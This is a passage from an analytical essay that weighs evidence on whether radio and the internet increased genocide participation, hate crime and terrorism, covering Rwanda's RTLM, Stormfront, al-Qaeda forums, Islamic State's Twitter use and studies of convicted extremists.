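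Participation in the genocide was higher where reception was better. Yanagizawa-Drott estimated that RTLM's broadcasts were responsible for about 51,000 perpetrators, roughly 10 percent of the total, and for nearly a third of the militia violence. He also estimated that spillovers into villages near those with good reception caused more militia violence than listening did directly. Militias that formed in one village may have gone on to attack the next, or their neighbours may have copied them.

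The figure of 51,000 refers to perpetrators, not deaths, and the court records are an imperfect count even of perpetrators. Some people made false accusations, and villages where the killers left no survivors may have had fewer witnesses. These errors would distort the estimate only if they were related to radio reception.

### Straus and Danning

Seven years earlier, the political scientist Scott Straus had argued that RTLM was not a primary cause of the genocide. Many rural people, he pointed out, could not have heard it, because the signal did not cover the whole country and only about three in ten households had a radio in the 1991 census. Much of the killing also took place in the first few weeks, before many of the most explicit calls for violence in the surviving recordings.

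Straus had also interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators in Rwandan prisons. Few said that the radio had led them to kill. More often they described a group of men, or a local official, coming to the house and demanding that they join in, and said they had feared what would happen if they refused. Prisoners have a reason to blame pressure from other people, but they could just as easily have blamed the radio.

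Events in Butare, in the south, support Straus on this point. The prefect there, a Tutsi, opposed the killing, and there was little of it in most of the area for almost two weeks. The new government dismissed him, and on 19 April its president gave a speech in Butare that listeners understood as an order to begin. Massacres followed within days, after a change in the officials in charge but no change in RTLM's signal.

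Gordon Danning criticised Yanagizawa-Drott's study in a 2018 article in *Civil Wars*. He argued that a map of signal strength measures who could have listened, not who did, and that researchers should check such estimates against what witnesses and historians know about how the killing spread. According to that evidence, local organisers played the main role.

Danning is right about what the map measures, but that alone would probably make the station's effect look smaller than it was. A more serious problem is that the ridges that blocked the signal may also have slowed soldiers and militiamen. Yanagizawa-Drott controlled for altitude and for distance from roads and towns, among other things, which reduces this worry without removing it. His spillover result also partly answers Straus's point about the shortage of radios, since a broadcast could affect people who never heard it if their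 neighbours acted on it. But the spillover estimate, and therefore the total of 51,000, depends on assumptions about how violence spreads between villages.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Straus accepted that broadcasts could have a marginal effect by reinforcing what officials were already telling people. If Yanagizawa-Drott is right, about nine in ten perpetrators would have taken part without RTLM. But the remaining tenth is still a very large number of people, and jamming the station might have saved many lives.

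Courts have not settled how many killings the station caused. The United Nations tribunal for Rwanda convicted Nahimana and Barayagwiza in 2003. On appeal in 2007, the judges upheld Nahimana's conviction for inciting genocide, but only for broadcasts after 6 April 1994. Inciting genocide is a crime even if nobody acts on it, so the judges did not have to count the killings.

A later experiment suggests how radio might have influenced people who did not believe it. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck (2009) had groups of Rwandans listen together for a year to a soap opera about either reconciliation between two communities or health. The reconciliation drama did little to change listeners' personal beliefs, but it did change their idea of how people around them ought to behave, and some of their own behaviour. A peaceful soap opera a decade after the genocide differs greatly from RTLM,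 but radio can evidently shift people's sense of what others will accept without changing what they believe themselves.

### Marshals and burgomasters

Khomeini's movement and the Rwandan government both had local organizers who could get listeners to take part. In late November 1978 Khomeini issued a message telling his followers to demonstrate. The CIA's *Opposition Demonstrations in Iran* (1978) describes the clerics in each mosque as the channel between the movement's leaders and the people. Followers who heard the message could go to their mosque for instructions. Vakili-Zad quotes an observer of one march of at least 100,000 people, in which groups came largely from particular congregations. Young marshals rode ahead on motorcycles to block side streets, and the march had first-aid teams, walkie-talkies and water.

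In Rwanda the state mobilised people through its local administration. Prefectures were divided into communes, each under a burgomaster, and communes into sectors, cells and groups of about ten households, each group with a person responsible for it. Officials had used this structure for years to call people out for compulsory communal labour. In April 1994 many of them used it to organise killing, which they often called "work".

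Some officials refused, including Édouard Sebushumba, the burgomaster of Giti, a commune north-east of the capital, who had people arrested when attacks on Tutsi property began. Giti had no massacre in the days before the RPF arrived. The rebels came early, so Giti had to hold out for much less time than Butare, and Straus thinks their approach helped Sebushumba keep control.

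## Bulletin boards and early websites, 1983–2010

American white supremacists in the early 1980s had nothing like Iran's mosques or Rwanda's local officials. They numbered a few thousand, in small groups that often quarrelled, and the Ku Klux Klan was losing members. Two of them, George Dietz and Louis Beam, each set up a bulletin board, a computer that answered the telephone. Anyone with a home computer and a modem could dial the number and read the messages, and approved users could add their own. Dietz, who had belonged to the Hitler Youth before he emigrated, sold neo-Nazi literature from West Virginia. Beam was a Texas Klan leader and a member of the Aryan Nations, an Idaho group that wanted a whites-only state.

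Beam's system, the Aryan Nations Liberty Net, opened in 1984 with phone numbers in Idaho, Texas and North Carolina. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, described it in a six-page report the next year, *Computerized Networks of Hate*. According to JTA's *ADL Report Shows That Extremist Groups Are Using Computer Technology*, callers found propaganda, the dates and places of meetings, and a list of "enemies" that included the addresses of ADL offices. Its operators claimed that only callers with special clearance could open the list of "race traitors".

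Justin Finger, who directed the ADL's civil rights division, worried about the effect on young people, many of whom used computers. But he said he saw "little evidence to suggest a great leap forward" in the spread of racist propaganda. He was probably right, if only because a board of this kind usually had one telephone line. Even three lines could serve fewer than 300 callers a day if calls lasted 15 minutes.

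The ADL estimated that the Aryan Nations and like-minded groups in the United States, Canada and West Germany had 2,500 to 3,000 members in total, according to JTA's *ADL Report Reveals Attempt by Rightwing Extremist Underground*. The most violent of these groups was the Order, which robbed armoured cars and murdered a Jewish radio host in Denver in 1984. Robert Mathews had founded it in 1983, before Liberty Net existed, with men he knew mostly through the Aryan Nations and other racist organisations.

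Alarm grew once ordinary households began to go online. By the early 1990s a few hundred bulletin boards served the far right. In February 1995 The Spokesman-Review, a newspaper in Washington state, quoted a researcher at the Simon Wiesenthal Center, a Jewish human rights organisation, who said that "the whole range of hate expression is out there". A year later Hoffman (1996), in *The Web of Hate*, a report for the ADL, called the World Wide Web an ideal propaganda vehicle for extremists and thought the Klan was trying to use it to revive its fortunes. The ADL was more careful about violence, writing in *The Consequences of Right Wing Extremism on the Internet* that the internet "does not itself cause extremist crime".

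### Counting sites and accounts

The Wiesenthal Center reported close to 14,000 websites with hateful content in 2011, six times as many as in 2000 (Chan, Ghose and Seamans, *The Internet and Racial Hate Crime*, 2015). The total number of websites grew about twentyfold over the same years, so hate sites became a smaller share of the web. The count also depended on the definition of a hate site. The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organisation that monitors extremists, used a narrower definition and listed only a few hundred sites at the end of the 1990s. Neither count shows how many people were involved, because one person can run a dozen sites and a site can stay online after its owner loses interest. Hoffman had already found pages "just sitting there unattended" in 1996.

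Registered accounts look more like members, and the best-known figures come from Stormfront. Don Black, a former Alabama Klan leader, learned to program while in prison for plotting to invade the Caribbean island of Dominica. He ran a bulletin board after his release and turned it into a website in March 1995. "We're reaching tens of thousands of people who never before had access" to white nationalist views, he told a reporter in 1996. The site grew into a discussion forum with birthday greetings, essay contests and a ban on racial slurs. According to SPLC's *Stormfront*, it had 5,000 registered accounts in January 2002, 133,000 in 2008 and more than 300,000 in May 2015.

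That total could only go up, since nobody subtracted the people who left. It also included opponents and researchers. The SPLC warned in *The Forums*, a list it compiled in 2005, that such numbers can be deceptive. Its own estimates of activity at Stormfront were much lower:

- Of the 133,000 accounts in 2008, it believed that about 20,000 belonged to active posters.
- Between late 2008 and 2016, according to SPLC's *Waning Storm* (2017), between 6,000 and 10,000 accounts posted at least once in a typical three-month period. About 1,000 a month posted in the most popular section.
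- In 2015 fewer than 1,800 registered users, or 0.6 percent of the total, logged in on a given day, according to SPLC's *20 Years of Hate*.

Activity on Stormfront stayed roughly level after 2008, while the number of accounts more than doubled. These estimates exclude people who read the forum without registering. There were probably many more of these readers than posters, and they count toward the forum's reach but not its membership.

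Organised white supremacist groups shrank while Stormfront was growing fastest. The National Alliance, then the leading American neo-Nazi organisation, had about 1,400 members when its founder died in 2002 and fewer than 100 ten years later. All the Klan groups combined had perhaps 5,000 to 8,000 members in the 2000s, compared with the second Klan's four million in 1924. Rallies were small too. The National Alliance drew a few hundred people to Washington in August 2002. Only about two dozen neo-Nazis came to a march in Toledo, Ohio, in 2005, which became national news because of the riot against it.

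The National Alliance collapsed largely because its leaders fought over the succession, so its decline does not show that Stormfront drew people away. Black did not think he needed members. SPLC's *Hate Website Stormfront Sees Rapid Growth of Neo-Nazi Community* reports him saying that people who stayed out of his organisation had once annoyed him, but that he had come to see the advantage. Devin Burghart, who studied hate groups in Chicago, doubted there was much advantage, because a white supremacist busy posting messages was not out organising in the neighbourhood. In 2005 some Stormfront users met in San Diego for the first time and talked for three and a half hours. The site's senior moderator, Jamie Kelso, was then predicting 500,000 members by 2010. Even the number of registered accounts had not reached that figure by 2015.

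### Where Stormfront's users met the ideas

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of Stormfront users where they first met its ideas. The closest evidence comes from small studies of volunteers. The Dutch sociologists Willem de Koster and Dick Houtman interviewed members of Stormfront's Dutch section for an article published in 2008. Several described the forum as a refuge from neighbours and colleagues who shunned them for their opinions, so they must have held those opinions before they joined. In 2010 the communication scholar Magdalena Wojcieszak published a survey of people on neo-Nazi forums, in which the more active participants held more extreme views. The forums may have made people more extreme, or people with more extreme views may have posted more.

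Some killers described the internet as a turning point. Benjamin Smith, who shot at members of racial and religious minorities in Illinois and Indiana in 1999, told a film-maker that "it really all came together" once he went online and read racist groups' literature. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine Black churchgoers in Charleston in 2015, traced his beliefs to a Google search for "black on white crime". He later registered at the forum Stormfront, where he tried to meet other racists in his area.

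The SPLC attributed almost 100 murders in about five years to people registered at Stormfront. Anders Breivik committed 77 of them in Norway on one day in 2011, leaving about 20 by others. At the American murder rate of those years, 200,000 people chosen at random would have committed around 50 murders in the same period. The comparison is rough, because many accounts were dormant or foreign, and the SPLC could count only killers whose accounts were discovered. Those killers included some of the worst racist murderers of the period, but the total does not show that joining the forum made people more likely to kill.

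### Broadband and racial hate crime

Chan and colleagues tested whether internet access affected violence in American counties between 2001 and 2008. They measured access by the number of companies offering broadband in each ZIP code, averaged over the county, and violence by the racial hate crimes that police forces reported to the FBI. Broadband companies prefer populous, prosperous places, which may have more or less hate crime for other reasons, so the researchers used the steepness of the land as an instrumental variable. Laying cable costs more on steep ground, and companies therefore entered hilly counties more slowly. The researchers let the effect of steepness vary from year to year, which allowed them to compare changes within each county and remove lasting differences between flat and hilly places.

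Chan and colleagues found that one additional broadband provider in a county led to 21 percent more racial hate crimes. One more provider is a large change in access, since the average county had only 1.56. They calculated that this would mean 865 more crimes a year. That is about 21 percent of the roughly 4,000 racially motivated incidents the FBI recorded nationally in a typical year, but the average in their own data was only 1,761 a year, and 21 percent of that is about 377. Comparing counties within a single year, without removing lasting differences between them, gave estimates from 67 to 271 percent, which are too unstable to rely on.

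A placebo test supports the direction of the result. The spread of broadband between 1999 and 2006 was unrelated to hate crimes between 1992 and 1998, so the counties that gained more providers were not already on a different path. The estimated size of the effect is harder to accept, because the FBI's national count of racially motivated incidents fell from about 4,400 in 2001 to about 4,000 in 2008, while broadband spread quickly. Something else may have been reducing hate crime everywhere, but it would have had to offset a very large increase. Police forces also report hate crimes voluntarily, and the researchers had no record of what anyone read online.

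Broadband's effect on racial hate crimes was concentrated in states with more racial segregation and in states where more people typed racial slurs into Google. In other states it was too small to distinguish from zero. Similarly, German radio broadcasts in the 1930s led to more denunciations of Jews in cities with a history of antisemitic violence. NYU Stern's *Increased Internet Access Led to a Rise in Racial Hate Crimes* quotes the likely explanation that people search for material "congruent to their beliefs". More broadband did not lead to more local hate groups, and having such a group nearby did not strengthen the effect. The additional crimes seem to have come from people acting alone. If so, the internet increased violence in these places without increasing recruitment, and the National Alliance's shrinking membership would have been a poor measure of the danger.

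### An online al-Qaeda

By the late 1990s al-Qaeda had a website, alneda.com, which it used for propaganda and messages to members, according to Denning's *Terror's Web*. After the United States drove the group from its Afghan bases in 2001, its supporters gathered in online forums, some of which required a password. The communication scholar Gabriel Weimann wrote of a "virtual training camp". In 2008 Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, claimed that online radicalisation had replaced face-to-face radicalisation. Tucker (2010), in *Jihad Dramatically Transformed*, questioned that claim, and the terrorism scholar Bruce Hoffman argued that al-Qaeda's central leadership was still active. American officials feared that al-Qaeda would send coded signals over the internet to sleeper cells in the United States. Mueller and Stewart (2015), in *Terrorism, counterterrorism, and the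 Internet*, concluded that there were no sleeper cells.

The forums were busy. *Determining the Role of the Internet in Violent Extremism and Terrorism* (Conway, 2017) reports that one leading jihadist forum had about 55,000 new threads a year in 2012, compared with about 70,000 at Stormfront. But users had good reason to distrust the forums. *'Terrorist' Use of the Internet* (Ramsay, 2016) reports that Saudi intelligence and the CIA jointly created one of al-Qaeda's most trusted forums. Jihadists came to advise one another not to plan attacks or try to join a group online.

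Benson (2014), in *Why the Internet is Not Increasing Terrorism*, argued that internet access had grown worldwide without a corresponding rise in completed cross-border terrorist attacks. He reasoned that governments gain at least as much from the internet as terrorists do, because online activity leaves traces that police can follow. He thought other analysts had started with attacks and then looked for internet use by the attackers. Since nearly everyone uses the internet, finding that terrorists do too is no more informative than finding that earlier terrorists used the post.

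*The Internet Does Not Increase Terrorism* (Bailey, 2014) describes Benson's list of al-Qaeda's attacks from 1995 to 2011. Benson found that deaths and injuries fell steeply after the 1998 embassy bombings and the attacks of September 2001. He attributed most of the decline to the loss of safe havens in Sudan and Afghanistan, where recruits could train in person. Several groups took al-Qaeda's name after 2001, but their attacks were local or in neighbouring countries, some of which had hardly any internet access.

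### Foiled plots and local wars

Benson counted only completed attacks, so his figures cannot show whether the internet led more people to want to carry one out. Governments spent far more on counterterrorism after 2001 and may have stopped plots that would have succeeded in the 1990s. Like Rubin's estimate for printing, Benson's is a net result, so the number of radicals could have grown even though the number of attacks stayed flat.

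Mueller and Stewart partly fill this gap, since their 61 cases of Islamist plots against the United States after September 2001 include many that failed. They found that the internet helped plotters but was almost never necessary. In 11 cases somebody looked for collaborators online, and usually ended up in contact with the FBI. In another, a professor in Beirut plotted with seven people he had met only online to bomb a commuter train under the Hudson River. None of them reached the United States, and the Lebanese police arrested him. Several plotters downloaded bomb instructions, but only the brothers who attacked the Boston Marathon in 2013 built a bomb that worked. Mueller and Stewart could not include the unknown number of plots that the authorities broke up too early to bring terrorism charges, or that people dropped because they expected to be caught.

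Leaving out domestic attacks affects the totals more, because most terrorism was local and a study confined to cross-border attacks misses most of the deaths. Bailey cites the Global Terrorism Index, which recorded 11,133 deaths from terrorism in 2012 and 17,958 in 2013, a rise of 61 percent. However, 82 percent of the deaths in 2013 were in Iraq, Afghanistan, Pakistan, Nigeria and Syria, where between 6 and 38 percent of people had internet access. Militants may have been online when their neighbours were not, but civil war is a much more obvious cause of those deaths than websites.

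Benson's data also end in 2011, and his article appeared in the summer of 2014, just as Islamic State was seizing much of northern Iraq. His evidence is therefore weak on social media, though it is good evidence against the fear that forums would replace training camps for al-Qaeda. He did not measure what would have happened to al-Qaeda without the internet.

### Did the groups that used the internet most do best?

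Ramsay complained that researchers had described what armed groups did online without comparing them with groups that did little or nothing there. The Lord's Resistance Army in central Africa became one of the world's most lethal and persistent rebel groups, apparently without ever registering a website. India's Maoist insurgents also had a very limited online presence. Al-Qaeda's hijackers occasionally used email and web searches in 2001, but Palestinian militants had hijacked several airliners almost simultaneously in 1970 without either.

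These examples show that a group can be deadly without the internet, but not that the internet gave no help to the groups that used it. The Lord's Resistance Army differed from al-Qaeda in almost every way, including by filling its ranks with kidnapped children, so comparing them can't isolate the internet's effect. Ramsay compared two more similar groups, Sunni militias in Iraq that had roughly equal importance and the same enemies. The Islamic Army in Iraq made inventive online videos, while the Naqshbandi Army's were dull. Ramsay thought it far from obvious that the Islamic Army did better on the battlefield, but he gave no figures for attacks or recruits and called for more research.

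Ramsay also compared the roughly 32,000 people who joined the International Brigades in the Spanish Civil War of the 1930s with the 27,000 to 31,000 foreigners who had gone to fight in Syria and Iraq by late 2015. The Communist International, with parties in dozens of countries, did much of the recruiting for Spain. The similar totals could therefore mean that the internet added little, or that it let a movement without such parties recruit about as many people.

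### Terrorism and the flow of information

Mahmood and Jetter (2018), in *Communications Technology and Terrorism*, examined up to 199 countries between 1970 and 2014. They began with a simple model of a person who divides their time between terrorism and paid work. The total return is

**(1 − τ)(βτ)^α + (1 − β)w**

where β is the share of time spent on terrorism, w is the wage, and τ is the state of communications technology, from 0 for none to 1 for instant news everywhere. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, so each additional effort brings a smaller gain. Better technology raises the second τ, because news of an attack reaches more people and plotters can coordinate more easily. It also raises the first, which is the chance of being caught. The time spent on terrorism is greatest when τ = α/(1 + α). If α is one half, the peak comes when τ is one third, and further improvements in technology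 help the police more than the terrorist.

In Mahmood and Jetter's model, attacks rise and then fall because of what they assumed about policing, so evidence for that pattern has to come from the data. They compared the yearly number of attacks in each country with an index that combines internet use, households with television and trade in newspapers. A straight line fitted to the data showed no significant relationship, which is roughly what Benson's argument would predict. A curve fitted much better. Attacks increased with the index up to about 0.53, near the level of India or Nigeria in 2014, and then decreased. The pattern held for both domestic and transnational terrorism and after controls for income, democracy and war.

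Underreporting could explain the rising half of the curve, since attacks in countries with few newspapers or televisions are less likely to enter the databases. Mahmood and Jetter got similar results when they counted only fatal attacks, which are harder to miss. The effects are modest. Moving from 0.45 to 0.55 on the index is associated with 2.8 percent more attacks, and moving from 0.55 to 0.65 with 5 percent fewer. Television and newspapers make up two of the index's three parts, and most countries had no public internet for the first half of the period, so the curve reflects the spread of television at least as much as that of websites.

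## Islamic State online and the records of convicted extremists, 2012–2023

Islamic State declared a caliphate across parts of Syria and Iraq in June 2014, the same year Benson argued that the internet was not increasing terrorism. The group had grown out of al-Qaeda's Iraqi branch. Al-Qaeda's supporters had met in forums that outsiders had to look for, but Islamic State's supporters posted on Twitter, Facebook and YouTube, where they could reach people who had never searched for jihadist propaganda. They circulated films of beheadings, and the group told Muslims everywhere that they had a duty to move to the new state if they could.

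That November Robert Hannigan, head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote that American technology companies had become the "command-and-control networks of choice" for terrorists and criminals. In 2015 James Comey, the FBI director, told senators that Islamic State's messages were like a devil on a follower's shoulder, urging him all day to kill. He had already warned Congress that foreigners who learned to fight in Syria might come home and attack. Brookings (2015) noted that the group's use of Twitter had fascinated policymakers and the media for nearly a year, but that some fundamental questions remained unanswered.

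### 46,000 accounts

Berger and Morgan (2015), in *The ISIS Twitter Census*, estimated that Islamic State supporters used at least 46,000 Twitter accounts in the autumn of 2014. They collected full data on nearly 50,000 accounts linked to the group's network and judged from hand-checked samples that at least 30,000 belonged to supporters. They estimated that supporters held another 16,000 among 1.9 million accounts for which they had only partial data. They could not rule out a total of 90,000 but thought 46,000 was closer to the truth.

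The count leaves out automated accounts, but a person with five accounts appears in it five times. It also covers about two months in which Twitter was closing accounts and supporters were opening new ones, so fewer than 46,000 were probably active at once. The average account had about 1,000 followers. Much of the group's success on Twitter came from 500 to 2,000 very active accounts, which tweeted in concentrated bursts.

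Slate (2015) described this network as "large, vibrant, and dangerous" and reported that 73 percent of the accounts tweeted in Arabic, 18 percent in English and 6 percent in French. Few of the accounts seem to have belonged to Western teenagers. In a sample of 20,000 accounts, 292 had revealed their location in a recent tweet. Of these, 28 percent were in Syria or Iraq and 27 percent were in Saudi Arabia. Three accounts were in France, one was in Britain and none were in the United States. Supporters in the West had more reason to hide their location, so the true Western share was surely higher. But many of the people spreading the propaganda had already joined Islamic State or lived nearby.

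### One in 4,400

The best count of recruits is in Cook and Vale's *From Daesh to 'Diaspora'* (2018), which collected official and press figures for 80 countries. It found up to 41,490 foreigners who had travelled to Islamic State's territory in Syria and Iraq or were born there to foreign parents. Up to 4,761 were women and 4,640 were minors. Western Europe accounted for 5,904 of the total, including as many as 1,502 minors. The similarity between the worldwide total and the number of Twitter accounts is a coincidence, because the total counts people over about five years, while the Twitter figure counts accounts over two months.

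Pew Research Center estimated that 25.8 million Muslims lived in the European Union, Norway and Switzerland in mid-2016, so roughly one in 4,400 joined Islamic State. Pew's area is somewhat larger than Cook and Vale's Western Europe, and some recruits were converts, but neither changes the order of magnitude. Worldwide, about one in 43,000 of the roughly 1.8 billion Muslims joined.

These are shares of the people the group wanted to reach, and nobody knows how many it reached. If only one in a hundred European Muslims saw its propaganda, recruits would be 2.3 percent of that audience instead of 0.02 percent. Even that would not be a persuasion rate, because the recruits included people who went because a friend or husband was going, and small children who had no choice.

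The number of foreigners who fought in Syria and Iraq does not show how much the internet added. In January 2015 the political scientist Peter Neumann estimated that more than 20,000 had joined the fighting there, more than had gone to Afghanistan in the 1980s. Afghanistan had attracted a comparable number without the internet, though over a longer period. Syria was also far easier to reach, since a European could take a cheap flight to Turkey and then a bus to the border.

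### Finland, Tunisia and Algeria

Islamic State recruitment rates varied widely between countries. If most recruitment happened through online propaganda, one might expect similar rates in countries where people were equally likely to be online. *What Explains the Flow of Foreign Fighters to ISIS?* (Benmelech and Klor, 2017) compares countries using estimates of fighters made by the end of 2015. Finland had the highest rate, at 1,591 fighters per million Muslims, though this reflects only 70 people from a very small Muslim population. Belgium had 699 per million and the United States 59. India, Indonesia and Pakistan together had 793 fighters out of more than 560 million Muslims. Austria, Ireland and the Nordic countries together had more fighters, out of fewer than 1.4 million Muslims.

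Among countries where Muslims were a minority, a 10 percent higher income per person was associated with about 5 percent more fighters. Less ethnically diverse countries also produced more fighters. Benmelech and Klor suggest that Muslim immigrants and their children find it harder to fit into rich, homogeneous societies and that this leaves some of them open to recruitment. National averages can't show whether those who left had felt excluded.

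The model also has no measure of internet access, which is higher in rich countries, so income may be a proxy for it. Income could equally be a proxy for being able to afford a plane ticket, or for better police records. But internet access cannot explain why Belgium's rate was twelve times America's, or why Tunisia had 547 fighters per million Muslims and neighbouring Algeria had 4.5. After its 2011 revolution, Tunisia released jailed jihadists, and for about two years a group called Ansar al-Sharia could recruit there openly. Algeria had a strong security service, and Algerians had recent memories of a civil war against Islamists.

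Recruits also clustered within countries. About 20 young people left for Syria from Lunel, a town of some 26,000 in southern France, and many of them knew one another. In Belgium, dozens of early travellers came from the circle around Sharia4Belgium, a group that preached in the street. *The Online Behaviors of Islamic State Terrorists in the United States* (Whittaker, 2021) reports that Sean Reynolds and Mohammed Hafez tested rival explanations for why people in Germany became foreign fighters and found more support for the influence of offline social networks than for online radicalization. Propaganda may still have played a part, since friends can watch it together. But if the videos had worked mainly on isolated viewers, recruits should have been scattered much more evenly.

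In *From Isolation to Radicalization* (2019), the political scientist Tamar Mitts estimated where followers of Islamic State accounts lived in France, Britain, Germany and Belgium and matched those locations with local election results. Followers in places where far-right parties won more votes were more likely to post in support of the group. Support also rose after terrorist attacks and anti-Muslim marches, especially in those places.

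Mitts used the far-right vote to measure hostility towards Muslims. That vote could be related to extremism because hostility drives some Muslims towards extremism, or because visible extremists drive their neighbours towards the far right. The rise after the marches is better evidence for the first explanation, though both could be true. She measured agreement with the group rather than recruitment, and only among people who already followed its accounts. In later work with Gregoire Phillips and Barbara Walter, she found that videos about the benefits of life in the caliphate increased support among viewers, while brutal scenes put off all but the most extreme. The beheading films that most alarmed officials may have drawn attention to the group while reducing sympathy for it.

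### Suspensions and closed borders

Twitter had suspended at least 1,000 accounts of Islamic State supporters by the end of 2014, and it became stricter in 2015. Berger and Perez (2016), in *The Islamic State's Diminishing Returns on Twitter*, followed English-speaking supporters from June to October 2015. They used one supporter's list, which was meant to help suspended users find each other again. In a month of near-daily checks, about 1.8 percent of the accounts on the list disappeared each day, nearly all through suspension. At that rate, about two-fifths of them would disappear within a month.

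Supporters wrote software to open replacement accounts quickly, but it helped them little. The four users who returned most often ended up with far fewer followers, and their follower counts stayed low even when Twitter went several days without suspending them. Berger and Perez found fewer than 3,000 English-speaking supporters' accounts at any one time. The estimate from a year earlier was 46,000 accounts in all languages, of which about 8,300 would have been in English. The number of English-language accounts therefore probably fell by about two-thirds, though different methods of counting may explain part of the drop.

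Many supporters moved to Telegram, a messaging service where users have to find and join a channel before they see its posts. One supporter quoted by Whittaker complained that only people who already knew "the truth" would enter such a channel, while the public was on Twitter and Facebook. Because of the suspensions, the group had lost the public audience that the old forums never had. Berger and Morgan had worried that isolating supporters might more quickly radicalize those who remained, but nobody has shown whether it did.

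Recruitment fell more steeply than reach. Arrivals in Syria and Iraq dropped from 2,000 a month in 2014 to 50 a month in 2016. Suspensions may have contributed, but in the same period Turkey tightened its border, governments confiscated passports and arrested travellers, and the caliphate began losing battles. In September 2016 Turkish troops and Syrian rebels captured the last stretch of the Turkish border that Islamic State held, which would have stopped most travel regardless of what was on Twitter. The group lost its last territory in March 2019, according to ICSR's *From Daesh to ‘Diaspora’ II* (2019).

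Comey's fear about returning fighters came true in Europe. Abdelhamid Abaaoud, a Belgian who had been to Syria, led the cell that killed 130 people in Paris in November 2015. But few of the 1,765 people who had returned to Western Europe by mid-2018 attacked anyone, and nearly half of the returnees may have been minors. By Cook and Vale's count, Islamic State and people it inspired had carried out more than 4,300 attacks by then, all but 140 of them in Syria and Iraq, where the group had an army.

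### Convicted terrorists in Britain and America

Comey's image of the devil on the shoulder best fits attackers who had never been to Syria. To assess the internet's role, researchers have collected the records of convicted terrorists and other extremists. *Terrorist Use of the Internet by the Numbers* (2017), by Gill, Corner and colleagues, covers 223 jihadists and extreme right-wingers who were convicted of terrorism in British courts, or died carrying out an attack in Britain, between 1990 and 2014. It excludes people who had gone to fight abroad, and its sample mostly predates Islamic State's campaign.

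Two coders read news reports and court documents on each person and recorded any evidence of various online activities. They found such evidence in 61 percent of cases. Overall, 54 percent had learned online about some aspect of what they intended to do, and from 2012 onward the figure was 76 percent. Twenty-nine percent had communicated with other radicals online, and 9 percent had tried to recruit there. Fourteen percent chose violence after seeing something online. Roshonara Choudhry, a London student who stabbed the MP Stephen Timms in May 2010, told police that a YouTube video had convinced her that women too had a duty to fight. She seems to have had no contact with any group.

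The weakness of the method is that journalists rarely report what a terrorist did not do. Fewer than 5 percent of the answers were a definite "no", so the coders also treated missing evidence as a "no". Taylor, Holbrook and Joinson (2017), in *Same Kind of Different*, pointed out that extremist media turned up in only 44 percent of the cases, a strangely low share for convicted terrorists. They suspected that much of the material never came up in court or in the press. They also noted that if one member of a cell downloads a video and shows it to the others, only that member leaves a trace of internet use.

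*Exploring the Role of the Internet in Radicalisation and Offending of Convicted Extremists* (2021), a report by Jonathan Kenyon, Jens Binder and Christopher Baker-Beall for the prison service of England and Wales, used the risk assessments of 235 convicted extremists. Professionals had written these assessments after reading restricted files and, usually, interviewing the prisoner. The researchers sorted the prisoners into those who had radicalized mainly online, mainly face to face, or through both. They extended the work to 437 people the following year. The internet became more important over time, and the mainly online group grew.

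Whittaker collected 231 cases of people who had acted for Islamic State in the United States between 2012 and 2019, using court papers, research reports and the press. About half had travelled or tried to travel to join the group, and 29 percent had plotted an attack. The internet played a part in 92 percent of the cases, and 80 percent of the people had used social media. Social media use was also common in the University of Maryland's PIRUS database, which covers American extremists of every ideology. A team led by Michael Jensen reported in 2018 that the share using social media had risen to around 75 percent in 2011–2016.

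### Nine in ten

Terrorists' use of the internet is, by itself, weak evidence that the internet radicalized them, as Benson argued about earlier cases. Around nine in ten American adults used the internet, about the same share as among Whittaker's terrorists. The rise from 54 to 76 percent in the British data may largely reflect the spread of broadband and smartphones.

More specific behaviour, such as looking at ideological material online, could be more informative. Seventy percent of the American cases had done this, presumably a far higher share than in the general population. But most people who become committed to a cause read about it, and before the internet they would have read pamphlets. To measure the effect of the material, researchers would need a comparison group of similar people who saw as much of it and did not act on it. Neither Whittaker nor Gill and colleagues had one.

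The number of terrorists might be a better guide to the internet's effect than their habits. Gill and Corner found no correlation between the growth of the internet and the annual number of lone-actor terrorists from 1990 to 2011, as reported in *What Are the Roles of the Internet in Terrorism?* (Gill, Corner and colleagues, 2015). They concluded that the internet had changed how such people learned but had not increased their number. However, their data, like Benson's, end before Islamic State's campaign, and the number of known terrorists can stay flat because the police have improved.

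### Online only, or both

The records of convicted terrorists mostly contradict Sageman's claim that radicalization had moved online. Gill and colleagues found that cases were rarely entirely online. The odds of having met other extremists in person were 4.39 times as high for people who had learned online as for those who had not. In the American data, the odds of having an offline network were almost seven times as high for people with an online network as for those without one.

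Some of this link probably comes from the coding. If the press wrote at length about one man and only a paragraph about another, the first is more likely to have both online and offline contacts on record, even if the two men behaved identically. That would make the ratios too large. It would not account for Whittaker's cases in which members of a cell met to watch Islamic State's videos together.

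Remotely directed plots are the hardest to classify. Nearly a quarter of the American sample carried out their plots alone but with someone else's guidance. Emmanuel Lutchman, for example, planned to attack a bar in Rochester, New York, on New Year's Eve 2015, on the instructions of an Islamic State member in Syria whom he knew only online. He also prepared in person with several people, all of whom were working for the FBI.

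Lutchman failed, as most people who plotted online did. Whittaker counted a case as a success if an attack went ahead or a traveller reached the caliphate, and 39 percent of his cases succeeded. People with an online network had about a third the odds of success of those without one, and people who had learned or planned online had about a fifth the odds of those who had not. The PIRUS team also found that extremists active on social media succeeded less often. In Kenyon and colleagues' British prison data, the police were more likely to stop the mainly online group's plots at the planning stage. Prison assessors also rated that group lower on commitment to the cause, intent to cause harm and ability to do so.

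The obvious explanation for the online group's higher failure rate is that people who praise Islamic State on Facebook attract the FBI. But the American figures exaggerate the difference. Most of the travellers who succeeded never faced an American court, so there are fewer documents about them and less chance of finding evidence that they used the internet. Whittaker also counted conversations with undercover agents as online networking, because the suspects thought they were talking to comrades, and plotters who confide in an agent almost always fail. The British comparison has a different bias. Possessing certain terrorist documents is a crime in Britain, so courts there convict some people who have only downloaded material, and including these people makes the online group look less dangerous.

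I still expect some of the gap to be real, because Gill and Corner found the same pattern among lone actors in America and Europe, where travel to Syria played no part. Those who had used online tools to prepare were less likely to kill or injure anyone. But some of the deadliest attackers left few traces online or offline. In the American sample, lone actors had nine times the odds of carrying out a fatal attack and were less likely than others to have learned or planned either online or offline. Several seem to have attacked on impulse.

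### Exposure and extreme views

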